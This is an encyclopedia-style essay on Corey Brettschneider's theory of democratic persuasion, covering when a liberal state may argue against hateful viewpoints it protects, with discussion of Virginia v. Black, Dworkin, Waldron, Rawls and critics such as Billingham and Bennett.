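# Democratic persuasion: when a liberal state may argue citizens out of illiberal views

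## Why is it hard for a liberal state to answer illiberal views?

Democratic persuasion is a theory in political philosophy about how a liberal state should treat citizens who reject the equality of other citizens. Corey Brettschneider, a political theorist at Brown University, developed most of it. Under this theory, the state must leave people free to voice discriminatory opinions, but it must itself argue against those opinions through speeches, school lessons, public holidays and spending. A "liberal" state here means one that guarantees basic rights, such as freedom of speech and religion, to everyone under its laws on equal terms, not one that is left of centre.

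Those rights rest on an ideal that Brettschneider calls free and equal citizenship, in which every citizen has the same basic rights and public standing. An illiberal view denies this to some group. Brettschneider calls a view a "hateful viewpoint" if it is openly hostile to free and equal citizenship, or only implausibly consistent with it. The label depends on the content of the view, so anger alone does not make a view hateful, and a calm, well-footnoted case for taking the vote away from a religious minority still qualifies.

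If a liberal state bans illiberal views, it uses force to decide which political opinions adults may voice and hear, and free speech rights exist to prevent that. If it stays silent, the views may spread until the people they target can no longer make much use of their rights. In *Averting Two Dystopias*, the introduction to a 2012 book, Brettschneider calls this problem the "paradox of rights". Liberals justify rights by appeal to freedom and equality, but the same rights protect groups, such as the Ku Klux Klan, that want to end that equality.

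### Two burning crosses

Two cross burnings in Virginia in 1998 illustrate the difficulty. On 2 May, in Virginia Beach, Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara drove a truck onto the property of James Jubilee, planted a cross and set it on fire. Jubilee, an African-American, lived next door to Elliott and had asked Elliott's mother about gunshots from behind the Elliotts' house. The next morning Jubilee found the partly burned cross about twenty feet from his house. On 22 August, in Carroll County, Barry Black led a Klan rally of 25 to 30 people in a field, with the owner's permission. Speakers insulted black and Mexican people, and one talked of shooting black people at random. The group then burned a cross some 25 to 30 feet high while "Amazing Grace" played over the loudspeakers.

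Virginia prosecuted all three men under a statute that made it a felony to burn a cross with intent to intimidate and treated any cross-burning as prima facie evidence of that intent. The judge at Black's trial told the jury that it could infer this intent from the burning alone, and the jury convicted Black and fined him $2,500.

In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may punish cross-burning that aims to intimidate. The constitution does not protect such a "true threat", in which the speaker wants the victim to fear bodily harm or death. But a burning cross can also be a statement of ideology or a sign of solidarity among Klan members. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing on this point for four of the nine justices, found that Virginia's rule about evidence let juries convict without asking whether the burning was meant to intimidate. Black's conviction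 therefore could not stand. The Court sent the cases of Elliott and O'Mara back to Virginia without deciding whether the state could still punish the two men.

Philosophers tend to use a simpler version of the case. In an interview, Public Ethics Radio's *Corey Brettschneider on Hate Speech* (2012), Brettschneider calls the burning on the lawn a "hateful threat", which the state may ban, and treats the rally as the expression of a viewpoint, which it may not ban. But a woman who watched the rally from a nearby lawn testified that the speeches frightened her, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Elliott and O'Mara may have acted out of anger over the complaint and not out of racial hatred. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the statute banned terrorising conduct, not opinion, and that Americans had almost always understood a burning cross as a sign of coming violence. Still, hardly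 anyone in the philosophical debate doubts that the state may punish a threat to a man at his own home, and the disagreement is about the rally in the field.

### Protect every view, or ban the worst

Brettschneider uses the term "neutralists" for people who want the state to protect every viewpoint, short of threats, and to endorse none. American law adopts the first half of this position through the doctrine of viewpoint neutrality, which bars the state from restricting speech because of the opinion it expresses. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down a city ordinance against burning crosses and other symbols that arouse anger on grounds of race, creed, religion or gender, because the ordinance singled out speakers on particular subjects. Virginia's ban on intimidation passed the same test because it covered threats against anyone, for any reason, though three justices would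 have struck down the whole statute.

In *A new map of censorship*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1994) defended the protection of racist speech on grounds of legitimacy, meaning what entitles a majority to force its laws on people who voted against them. He did not hope that truth would win in open debate, and he thought history gave little reason to expect racist speech to help refute itself. For a law to be legitimate, he argued, each citizen must have had a voice as well as a vote, with a fair chance to shape the decision before the majority made it. Dworkin thought the state should enforce laws against discrimination in jobs and housing, even against bigots who detest them. But such laws grow out of a whole climate of tastes and prejudices as well as formal debate, so a state that forbids bigots to add theirs has intervened too far "upstream" and spoiled its own right to make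 them obey.

Dworkin's argument doesn't require the state to keep quiet. A government that let the Klansman speak and then answered him would fully meet Dworkin's condition. In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2010), Brettschneider names Dworkin as an example of the neutral approach, but *Averting Two Dystopias* lists him among philosophers who would have the state promote an entire ideal of the good life. A person can believe that the state should protect all opinions without believing that it should endorse none.

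"Prohibitionists" would ban some hateful viewpoints, as most liberal democracies outside the United States do. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of James Keegstra, a schoolteacher who taught that Jews had "created the Holocaust to gain sympathy". French courts convicted the former actress Brigitte Bardot five times for remarks about Muslims. Dutch prosecutors charged Geert Wilders, a sitting member of parliament, with inciting hatred against Muslims, but a court acquitted him.

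Jeremy Waldron's *Dignity and Defamation*, based on lectures he gave at Harvard in 2009, defends hate speech laws on philosophical grounds. Waldron thinks the phrase "hate speech" is misleading because it suggests that the laws target emotions and stray remarks. In his view, the harm that matters comes from posters, leaflets, banners and other lasting, visible announcements that members of some group do not deserve equal citizenship. He compares this to libel, with a whole group as the victim. In a decent society, he argues, people can leave home with the assurance that they won't be humiliated, terrorised or shut out, because everyone visibly accepts everyone else's standing. Burning crosses and racist leaflets destroy that assurance even where the police still prevent violence. For Waldron, the purpose of bans is to protect the targets of bigotry, and he does not claim that they change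 what bigots think.

Waldron also replies to Dworkin with the example of Britain, which bans both stirring up racial hatred and racial discrimination in housing. If the first ban made the second illegitimate, a British landlord who turns away families of South Asian descent would have no duty to obey the housing law, and officials would be wrong to enforce it. Waldron finds this incredible and concludes that any loss of legitimacy is a matter of degree, and a small one if the speech law leaves people other ways to state their case. This refutes Dworkin's claim in its literal form, but a weaker version survives, since even a small loss of legitimacy is a reason to look for a remedy that avoids it.

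An older, harsher kind of prohibitionism is called "militant democracy". Its best-known theorist, Karl Loewenstein, wanted democracies threatened by fascism to restrict fascists' rights to organise and take part in politics as well as their right to speak. He defended this partly by describing fascism as a tactic rather than a set of ideas. *Averting Two Dystopias* rejects that description, arguing that fascists write books and make speeches that advance political claims, however vile.

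### The Invasive State and the Hateful Society

Brettschneider traces the disagreement to two fears. One is of an "Invasive State", where police vehicles constantly monitor citizens and prosecutors charge people over conversations in their own homes. Liberals usually picture such a government as fascist or authoritarian, but it could equally well be enforcing racial equality, and liberals who shared that aim would still object to its methods.

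In the "Hateful Society" the law fully guarantees privacy, conscience and free speech, while the culture treats women and minorities as inferior. Families teach daughters that they are worth less than sons. Lenders refuse minority applicants and employers pass over minority workers for promotion, and officials fail to enforce the laws against this. Racism and sexism then lead people who still hold every right on paper to stop speaking up, because these people no longer believe they can take part in public life as equals.

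No actual democracy closely matches either picture. Canada and Germany punish some hate speech without monitoring conversations at home, and Waldron can fairly deny wanting an Invasive State, since he is concerned with what people publish and display. But each camp tends to judge its own policy by the danger it prevents. Prohibitionists can ask neutralists what they would do about a town where Klan rallies are frequent and popular, and neutralists can ask in return who will decide which opinions are hateful once the state has the power to ban them.

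### Why protect opinions that deny equality?

Brettschneider's solution draws on the American philosopher John Rawls, whose terms are used throughout the debate. Rawls started from the fact that people in a free country never all agree on religion or on how to live. Each has a "comprehensive doctrine", a full religious, moral or philosophical outlook, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. For Rawls, a "reasonable citizen" is someone who accepts other people as free and equal and accepts that they will go on disagreeing. A devout believer who supports equal rights for heretics is therefore reasonable, while a white supremacist is unreasonable even if he is courteous and learned. "Public reason" is the requirement that political power rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A law against theft meets this requirement because everyone has an interest in security, but a law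 supported only by a verse of scripture does not.

Rawls also held that citizens have two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets people judge and follow fair terms for living together. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, an idea of what makes a life worth living. Brettschneider uses these powers to argue for viewpoint neutrality. If a state bans only opinions hostile to equality, it allows only some citizens to work out and voice their sense of justice, and so stops treating citizens as equals. The ban also wrongs citizens who never shared the opinion, because it prevents them from deciding for themselves to reject it.

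An example in the Public Ethics Radio interview, adapted from the free speech theorist Alexander Meiklejohn, illustrates the same point. A town meeting must decide whether to build a bridge on the north or the south side of town, and there are no good arguments for the south. A moderator who silenced the southern party would still wrong everyone at the meeting, including those who already favoured the north. This is a claim about respect, so it does not depend on whether anyone would have voted differently after hearing the bad arguments.

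The argument is more about speakers and listeners than about the targets of a hateful viewpoint, who also have moral powers. If a racist culture keeps those targets out of politics, equal respect seems to require the state to act on their behalf, though not necessarily through a ban.

On this account, viewpoint neutrality rests on a value that is not itself neutral, the equal freedom of citizens. This distinguishes it from state neutrality, the broader liberal principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over others. A government could respect either principle while breaching the other. A government that let everyone speak but ran advertisements urging people to become Catholics would restrict no opinion but would favour one way of life. If it confiscated racist leaflets but otherwise left people to live as they pleased, it would breach viewpoint neutrality without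 promoting any ideal of the good life. The neutralism that Brettschneider attacks goes further than state neutrality because it forbids the state to promote any values, even equal citizenship. Philosophers still disagree about whether state neutrality or public reason allows the state to persuade citizens.

### Separating force from speech

Brettschneider's third answer distinguishes the state's coercive capacity from its expressive capacity. The state acts coercively when it threatens people with a sanction to stop an action, an expression or a belief, and expressively when it speaks, teaches, honours and funds. Viewpoint neutrality governs only the coercive capacity. In the Virginia cases, the state may prosecute the men who burned a cross on Jubilee's lawn. It must leave a rally like Black's alone, provided nobody there threatens particular people, but its officials and schools should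 explain why the Klan is wrong. Brettschneider calls the whole theory "value democracy", and democratic persuasion is the part in which the state argues. The state may not coerce anyone or violate basic rights in order to persuade, and it may target only views that conflict with free and equal citizenship.

Force and speech are hard to separate fully in practice, because punishment also sends a message. The legal scholar Charles Lawrence argued for criminal laws against hate speech partly on the grounds that all state action expresses values and that criminal law would condemn racism clearly. Brettschneider, speaking to Public Ethics Radio, accepts that criminal law is expressive but calls it a "very blunt" form of expression. By banning an idea, the state tells people that it is wrong but also denies them the freedom to reach that conclusion themselves. An official who argues against the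 idea can tell them it is wrong without denying them that freedom.

O'Connor hints at the same combination in her opinion in *Virginia v. Black*. She quotes the legal scholar Gerald Gunther, who learned from his childhood in Nazi Germany to combine "denouncing the bigot's hateful ideas with all my power" with resisting any community's attempt to suppress them by law. Gunther was describing the conduct of a private person. Brettschneider asks the same of a government, which, unlike a private person, could suppress the ideas it denounces and speaks with the money and authority of all its citizens, including those it is arguing against.

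## Why might the state have a duty to argue for its founding values?

The idea that a government may argue with its citizens is old. John Locke denied that rulers may force anyone to believe, but he let them reason with people they thought mistaken, since it is "one thing to persuade, another to command". John Stuart Mill thought that private citizens should argue against bad opinions that the law leaves alone. Brettschneider cites both in *Averting Two Dystopias* but goes further than either, and argues that a state that keeps silent about the Klan fails in a duty.

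The duty is moral rather than legal, so citizens could blame a mayor for ignoring a Klan rally but could not sue. The legal scholar Frank Michelman noted that Brettschneider never asks courts to treat a government's silence as unconstitutional. Yamamura (山邨, 2017) endorses this reading in *ヘイト・スピーチに対する非強制的施策に関する原理的考察（二）*, a Japanese study of Brettschneider's 2012 book.

### From published laws to published reasons

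Brettschneider's main argument starts from the familiar principle that secret laws are illegitimate. It has six steps:

1. A law is legitimate only if the state makes it public, because people should be able to know when the state may punish them.
2. The state must also publish the reasons for the rights that limit its power, so that citizens know why they have those rights as well as what the rights are.
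3. The reasons for basic rights such as free speech are the freedom and equality of all citizens.
4. Free speech also protects opinions, such as the Klan's, that deny this freedom and equality.
5. People who see the state protect such an opinion may therefore misunderstand why it does so.
6. So the state must explain that the opinion contradicts the reasons for protecting it, and must try to persuade citizens to accept those reasons.

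Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 alone. People need to know the law to have fair warning of punishment, but a driver can obey a speed limit without knowing why it is thirty rather than forty. Brettschneider also relies on the liberal idea that the state owes a justification to everyone it coerces. If the state owes people reasons for using force, it plausibly owes them reasons for the limits on that force too.

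Steps 4 and 5 describe what Brettschneider calls "inverted" rights. He contrasts free speech with the American rule against an official religion. If a public school takes a cross down from a classroom wall, the action fits its reason, which is that the state should not endorse Christianity. But when police officers guard a Klan march, they protect people who attack equality for the sake of equality itself. A bystander could conclude that the state has no opinion about racism, or even that it approves. Brettschneider therefore wants the state to make its position clear. A court that protects a cross-burning at a rally, as in *Virginia v. Black*, should also explain why the burning cross is an affront to the values behind that protection.

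Under step 6, the state should persuade as well as explain. *Averting Two Dystopias* adds that people can easily co-opt an abstract value. Defenders of racial segregation in American schools claimed that "separate but equal" schools gave every citizen the equal protection of the laws, so they could have agreed with a government that merely praised equality. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why segregated schools were incompatible with equal protection.

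The example shows that a state sometimes cannot explain equality without criticising particular views, but not that the state must also try to win over the people who hold them. A clear public explanation might satisfy the first five steps even if no segregationist read it, so Brettschneider needs further reasons for a duty to change minds.

### When a private belief is public business

Brettschneider wants the state's arguments to reach beliefs that people hold at home, in clubs and in churches. His "principle of public relevance" holds that beliefs and practices that conflict with free and equal citizenship should change, even where rights protect them from force. In *A Transformative Theory of Religious Freedom* (2010), he applies this principle to religion, arguing that the state may try to transform religious beliefs that oppose religious freedom.

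For Brettschneider, whether a belief is private depends on how it bears on other people's citizenship, not on where people hold it. Parents who forbid a daughter to learn to read, for example, make a family decision that damages her chances of taking part in public life as an equal. Liberals have often treated private life as a place that politics may not enter, and Yamamura sets out two faults that Brettschneider finds in this view. The state must stop a rape wherever it happens, so no place is wholly beyond the law. People can also express contempt for others' equality in places where they violate nobody's rights.

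Brettschneider's hardest example draws on a case in Manitoba, Canada, where the authorities took a child from parents who had raised her on racist ideology. The actual case also involved possible abuse. Brettschneider thinks that without abuse, removing a child because of the parents' opinions would violate their rights, but the state could still criticise what they taught. Bennett (2017), in *Expression, Freedom of Speech and the State*, objects that a young child cannot judge such opinions independently, because her parents are forming the abilities she would need to judge them. The case may therefore concern harm to a child more than freedom of speech. If so, it is a poor test of what the state may do about adults who voice the same views to other adults.

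Brettschneider thinks people can have both a right to join a discriminatory club and a duty to leave it. When the U.S. Senate considered Samuel Alito for the Supreme Court, senators asked him about his membership in a Princeton alumni group. By Brettschneider's account, the group excluded women and African-Americans, and its members had opposed admitting them to the university, though the group at one point said it only opposed affirmative action. Nobody disputed Alito's legal right to belong, but the senators asked whether membership was compatible with a citizen's duty to treat others as equals.

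Brettschneider calls the wider form of this duty "reflective revision", meaning that citizens should examine their beliefs and adjust them to fit equal citizenship. Yamamura reports that he distinguishes a full version, in which people test their whole outlook against public values, from a partial version limited to discriminatory views that affect other citizens. Value democracy requires only the partial version. A believer who thinks that God ranks souls unequally has nothing to revise if she accepts that everyone has the same rights on earth. The political theorist Katharine Gelber complained that Brettschneider says too little about how people carry out this revision. The gap matters because the state can't force anyone to revise their beliefs, and he proposes democratic persuasion for when people don't do so by themselves.

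### How a state makes its case

In Brettschneider's theory, presidents, judges, legislators and local officials can all speak for the state in defending equal citizenship. Private citizens can defend it too, and his chief example is Martin Luther King Jr. Rawls called the U.S. Supreme Court an "exemplar" of public reason. Brettschneider adds that its opinions should teach the reasons for rights to legislators who want to ban hateful speech, to the public and to hate groups. He admits that few of their members follow the finer points of constitutional law.

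The state can reach more people through holidays, monuments and schools. Brettschneider cites Martin Luther King Day, Black History Month and lessons on the civil rights movement, none of which presents segregation as one respectable opinion among others. He also wants officials to fit their criticism to the group. If a group holds one discriminatory view among many acceptable ones, the state should criticise that view, or explain the reasons for rights, without condemning the group. It should condemn the Klan as a whole because, in his account, the Klan exists to oppose equal status.

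Governments can also apologise. From 1932 to 1972, American government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, left poor African-American men with syphilis untreated so they could observe the disease. They promised the men free treatment, concealed the diagnosis and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. President Bill Clinton apologised in 1997. As Yamamura explains, Brettschneider counts the speech as democratic persuasion because Clinton condemned the racism behind the study and appealed to the equality of all citizens. A private critic could have made the same moral argument, but only a representative of the whole people could apologise on their behalf.

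Bennett doubts that acts like these persuade anyone by argument. A holiday for King symbolises admiration and an apology acknowledges a wrong, but neither gives reasons that might persuade someone who disagrees. Brettschneider can reply that officials give speeches on such occasions and teachers give lessons, which do contain reasons. This doesn't fully answer the philosopher Virginia Held. In her review of Brettschneider's book, she found it disappointing on how a state should promote its values, and asked why a monument or "a few pious declarations" should have much effect against the messages of corporate culture.

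Some critics fear that democratic persuasion would give governments a dangerous new power. *Averting Two Dystopias* replies that governments already put up monuments and celebrate official holidays, and that the theory gives citizens a standard for criticising official messages that oppose equality. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the power is new, but it does not show that governments have a duty to use it, since it would not be wrong for governments to stop doing many of the things they do.

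### Four benefits of shared values

Brettschneider's book gives four reasons why citizens should come to share the values behind their rights. They concern the match between law and belief, the stability of rights, equality in daily life and the conduct of officials. Yamamura discusses each reason in turn.

The first reason is that democratic authority comes from citizens, so a system of rights that only an elite believes in is not fully legitimate. A government could make its laws more legitimate by changing them to match public opinion, but Brettschneider rejects this when the public opposes equality itself. If most voters wanted to take the vote from African-Americans, the courts should stop them, because the majority's claim to rule rests on the equal standing of every citizen. The state should try to change such opinions, but leave alone questions on which people can reasonably disagree.

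This argument contains a tension. If judges should protect black citizens' votes against a hostile majority, that protection is legitimate without the majority's agreement. Agreement may make a democracy better, but equal rights are binding without it. Agreement is also weaker evidence of consent when the government has worked to produce it. Brettschneider's ban on coercion eases this second problem because it leaves citizens free to reject what officials tell them.

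Brettschneider's argument from stability is a prediction that rights may not last if few people believe in them. Rawls hoped for "stability for the right reasons", in which citizens uphold fair institutions because they think them fair. Militant democrats doubt that words alone can protect a democracy. *Averting Two Dystopias* answers that bans can drive hate groups underground and win them sympathy as outlaws, while public criticism may stop their ideas from spreading even if committed members never change their minds. Brettschneider would accept a somewhat less effective policy for the sake of free speech. He also concedes that in some emergencies a country might have to suspend democracy temporarily to restore it.

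Bennett points out that Brettschneider offers no evidence that official persuasion works. Government campaigns for healthy living are often clumsy and sometimes counterproductive, and some people may resist a message because it comes from the state. Fox (2016), in *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion*, sees stability as a reason to worry about persuasion that does not work through reasons. Even if persuasion worked, the need for stability would support only a limited duty to persuade, since a sect with forty members does not endanger a constitution.

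The third reason is that private prejudice in daily life produces what Brettschneider calls the Hateful Society. He wants a democratic society as well as a justifiable government, so he thinks people should accept the values behind rights in their private dealings too. Many readers will find this the most natural case for democratic persuasion, because its aim is to protect the people bigotry hurts.

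Billingham (2019), in *State Speech as a Response to Hate Speech*, replies that endorsing inequality is different from causing it, a distinction he takes from the philosopher David Archard. A man who publishes an essay against votes for women endorses an unequal society, but his essay does not stop women from voting. Billingham argues that even if Waldron is right that some hate speech directly destroys people's assurance of equal standing, this would not be true of everything Brettschneider calls a hateful viewpoint, which includes much that is neither abusive nor threatening. Similarly, a club that refuses to admit someone denies them a membership, but this does not in itself make them an unequal citizen.

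Billingham's distinction defeats any claim that every hateful viewpoint undermines equality. But in the Hateful Society, many such views and practices act together. A town full of prejudiced lenders can keep a family from buying a house, whereas a single one is a nuisance. Brettschneider also notes that clubs like the Princeton group matter more when membership leads to jobs and to political or financial power. So the argument gives the state little reason to answer one isolated person with hateful views. It holds where discriminatory views are common or influential enough to limit people's lives, which someone has to establish case by case.

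Brettschneider calls his fourth reason "public trust". Police officers, prosecutors and clerks put the law into effect, and their beliefs influence how they do it. Officials who grew up in a society that rejects equal citizenship will probably protect it badly. Yamamura finds this convincing given that Japan's police did very little about hate speech before the country passed a law on it. The argument largely avoids Billingham's objection because it shows how a belief can lead to harm. An official who thinks that a minority deserves less protection can give it less. But a government could deal with much of the problem by choosing and training its officials well. Persuading the whole public is less direct, though it may help in the long run because officials come from that public.

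### Does protecting a view make the state complicit?

Brettschneider also argues that a government that protects racist speech and says nothing against it may become complicit in racism. *Value Democracy as the Basis for Viewpoint Neutrality* (Brettschneider, 2013) presents official criticism as the way for a state to check the spread of illiberal views while "avoiding complicity with the hate speech it protects".

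Billingham points out that Brettschneider sometimes seems to mean that a silent state really is complicit, and sometimes only that citizens may think it is. The first claim has the odd implication that a state that protects all opinions equally is complicit in all of them, including those of the Klan and of people protesting against it. Billingham thinks it more sensible to say that a state can protect a right without sharing responsibility for how people use it. He quotes the political theorist Nancy Rosenblum, who wrote that freedom of association is "no stamp of public approval".

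Bennett reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. A state could be complicit in a view by endorsing it or by failing in a duty to act against it. A state that is neutral between viewpoints endorses none of them. And if the reasons for free speech outweigh or cancel any duty to suppress the view, the state does not fail in its duty by leaving the view alone. Brettschneider might reply that the state has neglected a duty to criticise the view, not to suppress it, but this assumes the duty that the argument was supposed to prove.

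Complicity can also mean contributing causally to a wrong without approving of it. Police who keep a rally safe, for example, make it easier to hold. Billingham replies that such contributions are not always wrongful, and that denouncing the rally would not end the state's contribution anyway, since the state would still knowingly permit it.

The claim about appearances needs evidence, and Brettschneider provides none. Billingham offers little evidence either, relying mainly on his impression that people do not generally see the state as complicit in every view it protects. He may well be right about countries where everyone knows how free speech works. In discussing tax exemptions for charities and religious groups, he adds that a government could correct any misunderstanding by explaining why it grants them. That would be a form of state speech, but a much more limited one than Brettschneider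 wants, because officials can remove a false impression by saying that protecting a view does not mean approving of it, without showing why the view is wrong or trying to change anyone's mind.

Tuskegee is different because the government itself committed the wrong. A state in that position has good reason to repudiate what it did, and its silence could easily look like indifference. But that reason does not obviously extend to opinions that private citizens formed without the state's help.

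### The ideal as its own reason

Bennett divides the possible reasons for democratic persuasion into preventive ones, which depend on stopping the spread of hateful views, and expressive ones, which depend on the state dissociating itself from those views. Brettschneider seems to rely mostly on prevention, and Bennett thinks he has defended neither kind of reason well enough. Billingham thinks the theory cannot rely on complicity or on the assumption that hateful views always undermine equality. It must rest instead on a duty of the state to promote free and equal citizenship and oppose views that conflict with it, whether or not the state is complicit or the views undermine equality.

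This version survives both of Billingham's objections and fits the publicity argument, which starts from what a state owes the people it governs. It also fits a claim in *Averting Two Dystopias* that sets Brettschneider apart from other theorists of civic education. Amy Gutmann, Eamonn Callan and Stephen Macedo argue, mainly with children in mind, that teaching liberal values is compatible with rights. Brettschneider argues that a commitment to rights requires the state to promote the values behind them, to adults as well as children. On this view, black residents of Carroll County could expect their government to affirm their equality after Barry Black's rally even if the rally had won the Klan no new supporters.

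But a duty to promote an ideal could be much wider than a duty to prevent harm, because it could apply to any belief that conflicts with the ideal, including one that a person holds quietly and never acts on. Billingham accepts that state speech can be an appropriate answer to genuine hate speech, but he denies that the state has such a wide duty to bring the beliefs of citizens, churches and clubs into line with liberal values.

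## Which views may the state argue against?

Under what Brettschneider calls the substance-based limit on the duty to persuade, the state may direct democratic persuasion only at hateful viewpoints. These are views that are either "openly hostile to" free and equal citizenship or implausibly consistent with it. A view is implausibly consistent if its holders profess equality but no plausible understanding of equality fits what they believe.

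The phrase about hostility covers people who say outright that some citizens should have fewer rights, and the phrase about implausible consistency covers those who change their vocabulary to avoid criticism for the same view. Brettschneider gives the example of David Duke, a former Klan leader whose National Association for the Advancement of White People claimed on its website to want only "the equal treatment of all races". Brettschneider thinks this language masked clearly inegalitarian views and that the state should therefore criticise them as it criticises the Klan's.

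Equal citizenship is a political ideal that covers much less than equality in general. A man who never pays when he has dinner with a friend treats the friend unfairly, but he doesn't deny anyone's standing as a citizen, so the state has no reason to correct him. Brettschneider applies the same distinction to sexual morality. When the Senate considered Clarence Thomas for the Supreme Court, senators could properly ask about sexual harassment because it bore on whether he regarded women as equal citizens, but not whether a nominee had several consenting partners.

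These exclusions follow from the argument for persuasion. The state has a duty to explain the reasons for rights, and a mean or promiscuous person does not contradict those reasons. An official who condemned such people on the state's behalf would be promoting a comprehensive doctrine. Contested policies are also excluded because citizens who accept one another as equals can still disagree about what equality requires. Officials may take sides on these policies when they speak for themselves. Brettschneider also allows other government speech, such as warnings about smoking, which equal citizenship neither requires nor forbids.

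The limit also applies to particular beliefs within a religion. The city of Hialeah, Florida, banned the animal sacrifices of the Santeria religion but allowed similar killing of animals for other purposes. One councilman said he didn't believe the Bible allowed sacrifice. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1993. *A Transformative Theory of Religious Freedom* argues that the state should condemn only the councilmen's belief that their Christianity justified a legal ban on other people's worship, and not their faith in God.

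### The Klan and affirmative action

The Ku Klux Klan is the easiest case. Brettschneider wants the state to condemn it as a whole, and even Billingham, who wants a much narrower theory, agrees that the state may oppose it.

Brettschneider thinks the state should not condemn either side of the debate over affirmative action. Some people think equality requires universities and employers to give some preference to members of disadvantaged groups, while others think it requires them to ignore race. He considers both positions plausible interpretations of equal citizenship. He would also have opposed condemning the Princeton alumni group at the Alito hearings if its members had really objected only to racial preferences, as the group once claimed.

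As the Princeton example suggests, officials cannot apply the limit just by reading what a group says about itself. Duke and a sincere opponent of affirmative action could both demand equal treatment for all races. To tell them apart, officials have to judge from what else each has said and done whether the commitment to equality is genuine. Duke's history in the Klan makes his case easy, but a small club with a few ambiguous newsletters would be much harder to judge.

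Other views raise a different difficulty because the people who hold them are sincere but may be wrong about what equality requires. Billingham mentions support for the death penalty and opposition to state-mandated universal healthcare. Critics could argue that either view denies some citizens equal standing, and its defenders could dispute this. The limit settles such cases only if officials know how good the defenders' argument has to be.

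### Headscarves and priests

Some people see the Muslim headscarf, or the burqa, which also covers the face, as a sign of women's subordination, but many women who wear them see them as an expression of their own faith. According to Billingham, Brettschneider finds it unclear whether these garments conflict with equal citizenship and concludes that the state should not use democratic persuasion against them. A practice is apparently exempt from such persuasion if there is a reasonable case on each side.

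Brettschneider is equally cautious about the Catholic Church's refusal to ordain women. Unlike a headscarf, this rule explicitly excludes women from an office. But he argues that a church can refuse to make women priests without refusing them equal status in society at large. Lever (2015), in *Democratic Equality and Freedom of Religion*, quotes his claim that Catholics and Orthodox Jews "do not dissuade women from participating in the broader democratic society".

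*A Restrained View of Transformation* (Spinner-Halev, 2011) provides some evidence for this claim. In a 1995 letter, Pope John Paul II called for equal pay for equal work, fairness in career advancement and equal family rights for husbands and wives. Spinner-Halev isn't sure how this fits with a patriarchal church, but he thinks democracy is better off when Catholics try to work it out themselves, as Orthodox Jewish feminists are doing in their own tradition. He also points out that some Orthodox women sit apart from men in synagogue but are equal partners with their husbands at home, so inequality in worship does not have to spread to the rest of life.

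Garnett (2012), in *Religious Freedom and the Nondiscrimination Norm*, gives a different reason for caution. People discriminate all the time, in the sense of choosing by some criterion, and this becomes wrong when it denies someone's equal worth. Whether it does depends on its social meaning, or what the choice communicates in its circumstances. Garnett thinks this meaning was clear when Bob Jones University, a Christian institution in the American South, banned interracial dating. He finds it harder to see the all-male priesthood as demeaning. He adds that some wrongful discrimination is none of the government's business, even if the government would only speak against it. This would limit persuasion more tightly than Brettschneider does, because the state could not argue against some views that conflict with equality.

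Lever, by contrast, thinks Brettschneider may be too lenient. She argues that the Church's organised opposition to contraception and abortion devalues women's lives, and notes that some of its leaders have threatened to excommunicate Catholic politicians who depart from its position on abortion. Brettschneider had partly answered the first point in 2010, when he argued that citizens should have information about their legal right to abortion but did not ask the state to persuade them of its merits. The threats are harder to set aside because they concern how Catholics use public office, and so are not purely an internal church matter.

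Lever also asks how to classify Ultra-Orthodox Jews. Brettschneider's argument about society at large should protect an Orthodox synagogue that seats women separately but encourages them to vote and pursue careers. It would not obviously protect a community that discouraged women from doing either. The argument therefore does not exempt all religious groups, and officials would need to know a good deal about each community before deciding whether it is exempt.

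### Marriage law and a student society

A church's opposition to same-sex marriage differs from its rules about priests because it concerns the rights of people outside the church. Billingham reads Brettschneider's book as strongly hinting that this opposition conflicts with equal citizenship. In 2010 Brettschneider described Bob Jones University's opposition to a right to interracial marriage as contrary to equal citizenship. If the freedom to marry someone of another race is part of being an equal citizen, the freedom to marry someone of the same sex may be too.

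Billingham replies that many people with traditional views of marriage are civil and well-meaning and don't regard anyone as having less moral worth. This is a good reason not to compare them with Klansmen, but it doesn't fully answer the analogy, since a polite person without ill will could also oppose interracial marriage. Brettschneider's test concerns the content of a view, and a person can sincerely respect others while supporting a law that treats them unequally.

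Brettschneider's critics disagree about whether he would let the Church keep its tax exemption. Billingham finds a hint in the book that the Church should lose it for publicly opposing same-sex marriage. Calabresi (2014), in *Freedom of Expression and the Golden Mean*, reads the book as allowing the Church to keep the exemption but not the Boy Scouts, who excluded gay scoutmasters. He agrees that this exclusion violated equal citizenship but finds it "hard to discern a principle" that would separate the two organisations. Since two scholars read the book differently, officials probably would too.

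The most disputed case is *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010). The Christian Legal Society, an association of Christian lawyers and law students, required its members to accept a statement of values and conduct. They had to renounce sex outside "a marriage between one man and one woman". Anyone who unrepentantly broke this rule or supported a contrary position could not join. Hastings College of the Law, a public law school in California, refused to recognise the society's chapter as an official student group, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

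The Court treated the school's policy as neutral between viewpoints. Brettschneider instead supports the result because he thinks a public law school may promote equality and need not be neutral towards groups that reject it. Billingham reports him as arguing that the society's rule discriminated against gay people and so denied their equal citizenship. The society could not rebut this charge by saying that it objected only to conduct, because people do not choose to be gay.

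Billingham sets out several replies that the society's defenders could make:

- Even if people do not choose their sexual orientation, they do choose whether to have sex, so a rule about conduct is not a rule about status.
- The philosopher Kevin Vallier notes that some Christians have theological reasons for denying that people have sexual identities at all. They therefore reject an assumption on which Brettschneider's argument depends.
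- Garnett points out that the society did not exclude people for being gay. It admitted gay people who followed its rules and excluded heterosexuals who had sex outside marriage.
- Garnett also argues that an association does not usually demean people by excluding them because they do not share its aims.

Garnett's point about heterosexuals is weaker than it first seems, because the same words placed a much heavier burden on gay members. A heterosexual member who wanted a sexual relationship could marry and stay in the society, but a gay member could comply only by remaining celibate or marrying someone of the opposite sex. The argument about shared aims is stronger, since every association formed around a creed has to exclude someone, and a vegetarian society that turns away butchers does not question their citizenship.

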